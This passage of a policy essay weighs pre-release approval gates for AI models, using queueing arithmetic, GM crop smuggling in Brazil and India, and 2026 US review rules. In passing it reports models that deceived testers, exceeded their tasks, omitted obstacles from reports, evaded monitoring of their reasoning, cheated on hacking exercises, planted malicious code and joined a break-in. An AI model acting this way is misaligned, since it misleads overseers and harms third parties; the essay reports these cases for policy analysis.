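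A delay can do a lot of harm even when nothing becomes obsolete. The essay against an "FDA for AI" gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. According to the essay, experts estimate that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Propranolol was as useful in 1978 as in 1968, and the harm came from the years patients went without it. An equal wait for all AI developers would cause the same kind of harm, and the amount would depend on how much better each new model is than the one people already have.

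The lag would also widen the gap between developers and everyone else, because a rule about release does not stop *internal use*, meaning a developer's use of a model within the company before or without any release. Some gap already exists. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer their most capable hacking configurations only to vetted users. Under a six-year lag, a company could be writing its software and designing its next models with a system 18 generations ahead of anything outside researchers could buy and examine.

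### A short review can still mean a long wait

The lag includes the time an application spends waiting for someone to open it. Suppose developers submit 24 models a year, nearly twice the number of flagships in the 2025 count, to allow for more companies and smaller models. One team reviews them in order of arrival and takes two weeks on average, so it can finish 26 a year. That looks sufficient. But if submissions arrive at random and review times vary randomly too, the mean time from submission to decision is

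1 / (*c* − *a*) years,

where *c* is the number of reviews the team can finish in a year and *a* is the number of submissions. With 26 and 24, that is half a year. The review takes two weeks of it, and the model spends the other five and a half months in the queue.

The wait is so long because the team can't make use of quiet periods. When nothing has arrived, it has nothing to review and the time is gone. When several models arrive together, they form a backlog, which the team can reduce by only two a year on average. A little spare capacity helps a great deal:

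| Reviews possible a year | Mean time to a decision | Share of models waiting over 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 6 months | 52% |
| 30 | 2 months | 14% |
| 36 | 30 days | 2% |
| 52 | 13 days | About 0.01% |

Doubling capacity to 52 reviews a year cuts the mean from six months to about 13 days if the team works twice as fast. Hiring a second team that works at the old speed cuts it to about 18 days, because each review still takes two weeks. Either way, the staff would have nothing to review more than half the time, which a finance ministry might well see as waste.

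The six-month figure assumes that review times and submission dates vary randomly. If every review took exactly two weeks, the mean would fall to about 14 weeks, and if submissions were also evenly spaced, there would be no queue. Real submissions would probably bunch together more than random ones do, because developers watch each other. In November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a flagship model within 13 days. Six months is also a long-run average. An authority that opened with no backlog would take years to reach it, so good results in its first year would not prove that it had enough staff.

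If submissions exceed capacity, the average wait keeps growing. With 30 submissions and 26 reviews a year, the backlog grows by four models and the wait by about eight weeks each year. A little over two years after the authority opens, a new application would wait 120 days before its review began.

In practice, developers would withdraw some applications, since there is little point in waiting for permission to sell a model they have already improved on. Withdrawals keep the queue from growing forever. Suppose developers withdraw any application still unopened after 120 days. With 24 submissions and 26 possible reviews, the same assumptions imply that they would withdraw about one application in fifteen, and the others would wait about six and a half weeks for review to start. With 30 submissions, they would withdraw about one in six, and the others would wait about ten weeks.

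An authority in this position could report a stable backlog and a tolerable average wait while five models a year never received a decision. It would also spend much of its time on models that were soon to be replaced. It could avoid some of this by letting a developer replace its older model with its newest one and keep its place in the queue. Six developers would then never have more than six applications waiting, however fast they worked. Developers would have to lose this option once a review began, or they could make the reviewers start over every few weeks.

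### Delay as a goal

The delay may be part of a long review's appeal to people who want AI to advance more slowly. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*. They wanted time to learn more before taking a step that might do irreparable harm. No discernible pause followed, according to the same article.

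Some developers have since slowed down by choice. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold to strengthen its security and monitoring. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally also becomes riskier as they grow more capable. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model's development because of what the model could do in cyberattacks.

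But both the 2023 letter and OpenAI's pause concerned training, whereas an approval gate applies to release. A developer can train its next model while the current one awaits approval. The gate would slow development only indirectly, by delaying the revenue that pays for it or making investors doubt that the revenue will come. It would do little about the risks of a dangerous model inside a laboratory. It would do more about the risks of public use, including by criminals, because the delay gives everyone else time to prepare.

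Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give an economic argument that this sort of waiting can be worthwhile. They model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their main example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, the harm appears at a random time, after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The more capable the technology has become by then, the greater the damage. Every year without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming, so a planner who waits decides with better information.

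In that example, the planner should switch a sector to the new technology once

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *pλη* [ *Q*ₒ / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1) *Q*ₙ / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) ].

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies. On the right, *p* is the current probability that the new technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the harm would then appear, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket contains the loss from being stuck with the new technology. Its first part is the forgone value of the old technology, and its second is all future damage beyond what the new technology produces. The damage in a sector is *δ* times its output, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and *ρ* is the planner's discount rate.

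Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%, the old technology's growth at 2%, and the damage at one to five times output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, it should take about 40 years to spread to every sector, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because damage grows along with capability. This result is sensitive to the assumed numbers, because raising growth (*g*ₙ) from 2.6% to 3.8% shrinks the gap between the discount rate and growth (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) from 1.4 to 0.2 percentage points, so future damage counts seven times as heavily. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the benefit, faster growth calls for faster adoption, although any chance of large damage justifies a longer wait.

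The paper's argument supports caution over decades but gives little support for a wait of a few months. Its rule for updating beliefs lowers the probability of harm from 20% to 19.9% after 30 quiet days, and to about 16% after six quiet years. The paper also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so the planner loses nothing by waiting at first. That assumption fits poorly with AI models that people already find useful.

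Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. This strengthens the case for waiting, but it is doubtful for AI, since many faults in a model come to light only when large numbers of people use it. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk, and they suggest that experiments in a few sectors could be worthwhile. Where taxes can't be tailored to each sector, they favour keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a better record and letting the others adopt it freely. That policy is narrower than an approval gate for a general-purpose model, which holds back its use in homework as well as in power stations.

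These doubts weaken their timetable more than they weaken their argument for government intervention. A company that bears only part of the damage its product might cause will adopt or release it too early, even if it judges the risk correctly.

### Refusing a model that will soon be replaced

Rapid replacement also has an advantage for regulators, because the public loses less when they refuse a model. If an authority had refused MON 810 maize in 1998, farmers would have lost a crop that some of them still grew 26 years later. If an authority refuses an AI model, people keep using the previous one until the developer produces a better candidate.

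OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model carries out without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In tests the model had been too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what it was asked to do.

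OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Because of the refusal, its customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on which October release date OpenAI had in mind. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra had been OpenAI's best offering for 75 days, almost exactly the company's median for 2025, so the refusal prevented an early upgrade but did not slow OpenAI's usual pace.

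Scrapping Astra 6.1 caused only a short delay partly because OpenAI did not have to start again. The company said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*), and the Associated Press described the decision as a delay (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). If the fault had been in the base model, the wait could have been much longer. OpenAI also made the decision before the planned release date. An authority that took three months to reach the same verdict would have added those months to the wait. Three refusals in a row, with a new candidate every 120 days, would leave the public with the same model for about an extra year.

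Refusing to release even one model can hurt its developer. Jackson writes that some users promised to move to Anthropic's models, and that OpenAI had to drop the model a day before its annual event for software developers. He approves of the decision but thinks a government should have made it, because a company under such pressure can't be relied on to hold back its own products every time it should. Rivals further behind have even more reason to release a model that falls short.

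The replacement was not clearly safer than the model already on sale. According to OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. It was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they do not measure how much OpenAI improved on the version it shelved. But they show that rejecting a bad model gives a developer more time without guaranteeing that the next candidate will be better than the model people already have.

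### Safer successors and defensive uses

Waiting for approval delays good models as well as bad ones. If the next model is safer than the current one, each week of review keeps people on the more dangerous model for another week.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) suggests how much behavior can differ between an older model and its replacement. It compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on very hard hacking exercises, in which a model could cheat by attacking the systems around the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help that people had disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and these results suggest that its customers used a worse-behaved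 model during that time.

There are two reasons not to take that at face value. First, OpenAI used the weeks to strengthen the safeguards, so the delay helped to produce the safer model. Second, Jackson reports that on 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented false identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into public projects. The institute and the company tested different things, so both sets of results may be sound. But an authority could not speed up a model's approval simply because its developer called it safer, since that is one of the main claims a review would have to check.

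The harm to defenders is easier to see. Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. During OpenAI's tests, it found two such flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in a browser, and the company began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Each week that defenders go without such a model, flaws like these stay open, and attackers may find them first with other tools.

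An authority could, however, give some users early access to a model while it reviewed the general release. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced security abilities to a small group of testers first and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Even the essay against an "FDA for AI" describes early access for defenders as reasonable. Security teams at large companies and the maintainers of widely used software would benefit most, and ordinary users would receive their repairs as updates. Uses outside security, such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud, would still have to wait unless the authority made exceptions for them too.

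## How a slow gate is avoided

Early access for selected users works only if everyone else waits, and the longer the wait, the more people stand to gain by finding a way around it. Suppose a company would earn *g* a day by releasing a product without permission, the authority takes *T* days to decide, and the company expects a penalty *F* with probability *p*. Breaking the rule pays if

*gT* > *pF*.

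Only the left side grows with each day of delay, so any fixed penalty stops deterring once the delay is long enough. The same reasoning applies to legal ways around the rule, such as launching in another country, with the cost of doing so in place of the expected penalty.

The fines in the EU's AI Act give a rough idea of how long an approval delay would have to be before a company gained by ignoring it. The Act does not require approval before release, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company takes in 3% of its annual turnover in about 11 days. If an approval gate carried the same fine, and a new model raised the company's turnover by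 10%, the extra revenue would equal the fine after about 110 days. If the company thought it had an even chance of escaping the fine, the extra revenue would equal the expected fine after 55 days. Over six years the extra revenue would be 20 times the full fine.

Revenue overstates the temptation to sell an unapproved model, because only part of it is profit. The power to take a model off the market is a stronger deterrent than the fine, since it ends the gain. An authority could also fine the company for each day an unapproved model is on sale, so that the penalty grows with the offence.

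### Soybeans in southern Brazil

Brazil's biosafety commission approved Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean, which tolerates the herbicide glyphosate, in September 1998. Greenpeace and a consumer group sued immediately, and in 1999 a court suspended the approval before anyone had legally planted the crop. The appeal was still pending in October 2003, according to *Genetically Engineered Soybeans* (Schnepf, 2003), a report for the US Congress.

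Many farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, planted the soybeans anyway, using seed smuggled from Argentina. Industry sources quoted in Down To Earth's *Sao Paulo* (1999) expected the smuggled seed to cover a million hectares that year. The state government planned a crackdown, but it had little effect. In one district, a group of farmers brought back some seed from Argentina to test, and by the 2002/03 season GM soybeans covered practically all of the district's 66,000 hectares of soy, according to Dawn's *Brazil farmers make first legal GM soya planting*. By 2003, GM soybeans made up an estimated 80% of the state's soybean crop and 10% to 20% of Brazil's.

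The delay explains only part of the smuggling. Some farmers had already grown smuggled seed for two or three seasons when the court stepped in, according to a press report republished by IATP, a US farm policy institute. Brazilian growers also saved $9.30 to $15.50 an acre, by the American Soybean Association's estimate, because they didn't pay Monsanto's technology fee. Some might have preferred smuggled seed even if legal seed had been available.

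Strictly enforcing Brazil's ban on GM soybeans would have meant burning the crops and imprisoning growers for one to three years. But by 2003 so many farmers were breaking the law that the agriculture minister, who wanted to legalise GM soybeans quickly, and the environment minister, who did not, agreed that enforcing it would do great damage to the country's farming. China, the largest importer, added to the pressure by refusing GM soybeans that the exporting country had not approved.

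In March 2003 the government allowed farmers to sell the illegal harvest. In September it let them plant GM soybeans for one more season if they already had the seed and signed a pledge not to buy more from untraced sources. Schnepf thought full legalisation might be the only viable solution left.

Brazil had legalised commercial GM crops by late 2005, but companies still needed permission for each product. That December, a state politician said a company in Rio Grande do Sul was selling GM maize smuggled from Argentina, according to eFeedLink's *Illegal GM corn sold in Brazil* (2005).

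### Cotton in Gujarat

In India a seed company broke the rule by selling a GM crop as an ordinary one. Bt cotton carries a bacterial gene that protects it against bollworms, the crop's main pest in India. Mahyco, Monsanto's Indian partner, began biosafety tests in 1997 and asked in June 2001 for permission to grow the cotton on a large scale. The government's Genetic Engineering Approval Committee told it to repeat the field trials.

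Meanwhile Navbharat Seeds, a company in Ahmedabad, was selling cotton with the same gene without approval, marketing it as a conventional hybrid called Navbharat 151. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001), scientists tested a packet of the seed and then plants in the fields, and found the gene in both. On 18 October 2001 the government committee ordered the state of Gujarat to uproot and burn the crop and to arrange compensation for farmers.

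By then the hybrid covered nearly 11,000 acres, and farmers had already picked cotton from it twice. State officials said the order would be hard to carry out, and on 31 October the committee softened it. The revised order required Gujarat to buy the remaining harvest, destroy the seed, store the fibre and clear the fields after picking. On 23 November Devraj (2001) reported that nobody had carried out the original order.

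India approved three of Mahyco's hybrids in 2002. It also barred Navbharat from the cotton seed business and prosecuted it, but illegal Bt cotton kept spreading. Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha (2011), in *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India*, give these areas, with the illegal ones estimated from industry and press sources:

| Year | Approved Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal Bt cotton (million hectares) |
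|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2003 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2004 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2005 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2006 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

A slow approval process gave the illegal seed trade time to start, and high prices then helped to keep it going. Even after farmers could buy approved seed, the illegal trade grew about fiftyfold in three years. Approved seed cost four times as much as ordinary hybrid seed, and at first farmers had only three approved hybrids to choose from. The area planted with illegal seed began to fall in 2006, after the committee had approved many more hybrids and as state governments forced prices down.

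India still has unapproved cotton, which now carries genes for herbicide tolerance. In a survey of more than 80 farm households for Down To Earth's *Silent spread*, everyone knew the seed was probably illegal, and nearly half admitted obtaining it.

### Crops approved abroad and pending in Europe

A slow gate can also come under pressure even when nobody breaks the law. In *asynchronous approval*, a crop is legal in the exporting country but not yet approved in the importing country. Grain from many farms passes through the same silos and ships, so traces of a new GM crop can end up in a cargo bound for Europe. The EU has a zero-tolerance policy on unauthorised GM material, so a trace can make a whole shipment illegal.

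In 2011 the EU relaxed this slightly for animal feed. It set a "technical zero" of 0.1%, which the European Commission describes as the lowest level that official laboratories can measure reproducibly. The tolerance covers crops whose EU authorisation has expired, and crops that another country has authorised and for which an EU application has been pending for more than three months. A company therefore can't benefit from the tolerance for a new crop unless it has applied in the EU.

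The feed industry said this was not enough. According to World Grain's *E.U. adopts a technical solution to GMO traces*, an industry representative warned that Europe might lose access to US and Brazilian maize products within months, because farmers there were planting crops the EU would probably not approve before the harvest. The EU has also tried to reduce the gap by asking companies to apply in the EU first, according to an EU presentation published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

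### Releasing a model abroad first

AI developers already release some models later in Europe than in the United States, or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these models in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers tentatively name regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases.

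One of the delays affected Claude 3 Opus, the best model then available. Anthropic brought its app to the EU 71 days after the American launch and replaced the model 108 days after that launch, so European app users had Opus as the company's best model for only about a third as long as Americans did. Software developers in the EU had access from the start.

None of these delays came from an approval gate. The main cause was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none among the public releases of early 2026. The study shows that developers will launch without Europe when European law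 makes a launch difficult. The study can't test the prediction that American companies would launch abroad first to escape an American gate, because it measures every delay against the US release date.

A country can close this route for its own companies by requiring permission for a release anywhere in the world. US export controls already reach that far. GovAI reports that these controls led Anthropic to pull two models, the widely available Fable and the version of Mythos offered to selected organisations. The EU could only keep an American developer's model off its own market, and Europeans would then wait while everyone else used it. Even that would achieve little for an open-weight model, because people in Europe could download it from a server abroad.

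### Switching to foreign open-weight models

Businesses that can't get the newest American model may turn to a foreign one. Castro, who opposes any requirement for approval before release, predicts that a US requirement would burden American companies while foreign developers kept publishing open-weight models.

Many American companies already use such models. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House committees on Homeland Security and the Chinese Communist Party, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

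Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would not show how widely American businesses use these models.

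The chairmen say that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive in quality with leading American systems. They do not list approval lag as a cause, so the investigation shows that businesses will readily use foreign models, but not that delay drives them to do so. A gate would probably make Chinese models more attractive, since the best American model on sale would be older.

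The benefit of holding a model back depends on how far behind foreign developers are. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This is only one comparison of one skill, but if the gap is typical, holding back an American model for more than about five months because of its hacking skills would do little to keep those skills from attackers.

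A gate might also lengthen the gap, because Chinese developers could not use public accounts to extract capabilities from a model still awaiting approval. The chairmen say that much of these developers' progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, partly by collecting those models' outputs through fraudulent accounts. Zhipu caught up with Mythos Preview in this skill even though access to that model was restricted, but other capable American models were on sale in the meantime.

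To close this route, a law would have to cover the use of unapproved models as well as their release. The chairmen recommend something similar on security grounds. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to create an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Such a list would be hard to check, because anyone can download a model, modify it, rename it and build it into something else.

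### Using a model without releasing it

A gate at release does not restrict internal use, so a developer waiting for permission loses revenue from customers but can still use the model for its own software and research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Developers would use their models this way with or without a gate. The claim that a longer approval lag would lead them to keep their best models in-house for longer is only a prediction.

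Internal use also carries risks. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give their staff versions of a model that comply with any request, and may let a model change code or start training other models, which they would not let a customer's chatbot do. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports that OpenAI later found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that model.

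Whether existing law covers internal use often depends on interpretation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reviews more than 20 legal texts and concludes that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those it develops and uses solely for scientific research. Laws in California and New York mention internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would have allowed enforcement only after external release.

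Requiring a company to get permission before it first uses a model for real work, internally or externally, would close the gap but would be hard to apply. A company has to run a model to test it, and the line between an experiment and ordinary work is unclear when the work is AI research. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems can change continuously because they have no customers who need a stable version, so permission could soon be out of date.

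Regular reports are easier than approvals to combine with frequent model changes, and California and New York already require quarterly summaries of internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers describe what their internally used models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is responsible. Reports would not make developers wait, but they would show an authority how far a company's internal models had moved ahead of the ones the authority had reviewed. Some bills go further and would bring internal use under ongoing oversight.

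### Calling a new model an update

If updates to an approved model don't need a new permission, a developer has a reason to call its next model an update. Navbharat similarly registered its genetically modified cotton in Gujarat as a conventional hybrid. Inspectors could identify the modified cotton by testing for a single gene, but no such test exists for AI, because comparing two models' weights does not show whether the differences matter.

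There is no documented case of an AI developer disguising a new model to escape a review, but laws that require reports or assessments already leave room for it. Kwon and Casper note that EU rules require developers to reassess their most capable general-purpose models when the models' abilities change materially, but let developers decide which changes are material. The laws in California and New York do not define which changes require a new disclosure between regular reports.

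An approval gate would need a definition of *substantial modification*, a change to an approved product large enough to require a new review. The definition should use criteria an outsider can check, such as the amount of further training, the results of a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities, and access to new tools. The authority would also need the right to run the tests itself. Any such threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, as do the size thresholds that decide which models need approval.

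### Are AI developers easier to police than seed growers?

Brazil had to deal with thousands of farmers, whereas only a few companies make frontier models. These companies train their models in large data centres that are hard to hide, and many of their customers are businesses with lawyers and reputations to protect. If a well-known developer released a model without permission, an authority could find out fairly quickly and fine the developer or stop its sales.

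The history of Bt cotton partly supports this argument. Ramaswami and colleagues dispute a government official's claim that illegal seed was impossible to control on such a scale. Workers have to pollinate hybrid cotton by hand, and seed saved from the harvest performs worse, so farmers who wanted the best yields depended on a limited number of skilled producers. The state had the power to raid those producers and seize their stock. Established seed companies with brands to protect mostly bought licences for Monsanto's gene, and large AI customers would probably do the same in a similar position.

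But Gujarat did not use its powers. Ramaswami and colleagues suggest this was because the illegal seed was very profitable for farmers, which gave politicians a strong reason to do nothing. Having few producers to police doesn't help if the government won't act against a product that voters like. A government that had kept a popular AI model waiting for a year could face the same problem, although a large foreign company might attract less sympathy than cotton farmers.

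Open weights weaken the argument further. Prosecuting Navbharat did not stop the illegal trade because other people, many of them its former contract growers, already had the plants needed to produce the seed. Similarly, an authority could punish a developer for publishing a model's weights without permission, but the copies would remain in use. Weights are also easier to reproduce than hybrid cotton because every copy works as well as the original. In this respect they are more like Roundup Ready soybeans, which farmers could save from one harvest and plant the next year.

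Running a large model still takes a lot of computing power, so an authority could require cloud companies to refuse unapproved models. That rule would affect a business like Airbnb, which runs its Chinese models on American servers. It would do less to stop criminals, who could use servers in another country. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models.

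## Reviews measured in weeks: the United States and China

The longer approval takes, the more reason people have to get around it, so an obvious remedy is to cap the wait. A *fixed review window* is a review that must end by a set date, whatever the reviewers have found. In 2026 the US government adopted something close to this for the most capable AI models, though it maintains that participation is voluntary. China has required companies to register public AI services since 2023, and treats a new service very differently from an update to an existing one.

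### From 90 days to 30

In May 2026 the Trump administration drafted an executive order under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony, then canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already in the air. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, had telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly told him that some in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

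Steve Bannon, another ally of the president, had joined more than 60 like-minded figures days earlier in urging him to make testing mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that wanted the order signed. Some in the industry had asked for a 14-day window. On 2 June Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

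One argument for the cut was that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. That was usually true in 2025. Of the ten flagships that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replaced that year, seven had been current for less than 90 days, but only one for less than 30 and none for less than 14.

The ten models stayed current for a median of about 66 days. At that rate, a 90-day wait applied equally to every developer would have left the public about 1.4 generations behind, and a 30-day wait would have left it a little under half a generation behind.

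Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubt that the government has the staff for long reviews. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, a government that kept each model for 90 days would have about six under review at any time, compared with about two if it kept each for 30 days. But the shorter window saves staff only if reviewers do less work on each model, because doing the same tests in a third of the time takes just as many people.

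### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. The review starts with a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the agencies choose a threshold on this test. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and then designates a model that reaches the threshold as a "covered frontier model". Only cyber abilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would not be covered.

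A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The section ends by specifying that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models.

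The 30 days run only until the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer. The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for agreeing on the partners, and it doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. If the designation takes ten days, the government uses its full 30, and the partners then have the model for two weeks, the public launch would come 54 days after the developer first asked.

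The approval lag could also be much shorter than 30 days, because a developer can give the government access to a model while still testing it. Sacks, who accepted the revised order, said the shorter window let companies comply without delaying their releases. He also said officials had agreed to apply it only to models with a step change in cyber capability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not to incremental versions. The order itself contains no such limit. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not learn whether a model is covered until it asks, which makes a launch date hard to plan. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they were under review.

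### Two interventions in June

On 12 June, within two weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department used a different law to apply export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw both from public access. The order's disclaimer did not prevent this, because it governs only how to read section 3 and does not affect agencies' other legal powers. By November, Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model.

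OpenAI was next, announcing GPT-5.6, whose largest version is called Sol, on 26 June. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch that day. In a later system card, OpenAI described the models as a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability, the kind of change the order was meant to catch.

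Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who the partners were, but Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that nobody had access without specific White House approval. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* dates the public release to 9 July.

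The public therefore waited 13 days. This is an unusually clean measurement of approval lag because OpenAI said when it would otherwise have launched the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so GPT-5.6 Sol was its best public model for at most 56 days. Without the request, that period would have been up to 69 days, so the wait shortened it by 19%.

Neither case shows how the 30-day window works in practice, because the agencies had not yet designed it. In June the government was improvising. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation told Politico that his ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed. By early July the administration was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models, according to *US in talks with AI companies over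 voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework on 1 August but did not publish it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the administration showed the text to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories because everyone else has to guess at the rules.

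The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Democrats in Congress were pressing for it in early October, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to the text, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

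The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested many American models before release. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. If the American framework is the reason, faster review in the United States has meant losing an experienced second reviewer, but the secrecy makes this impossible to check.

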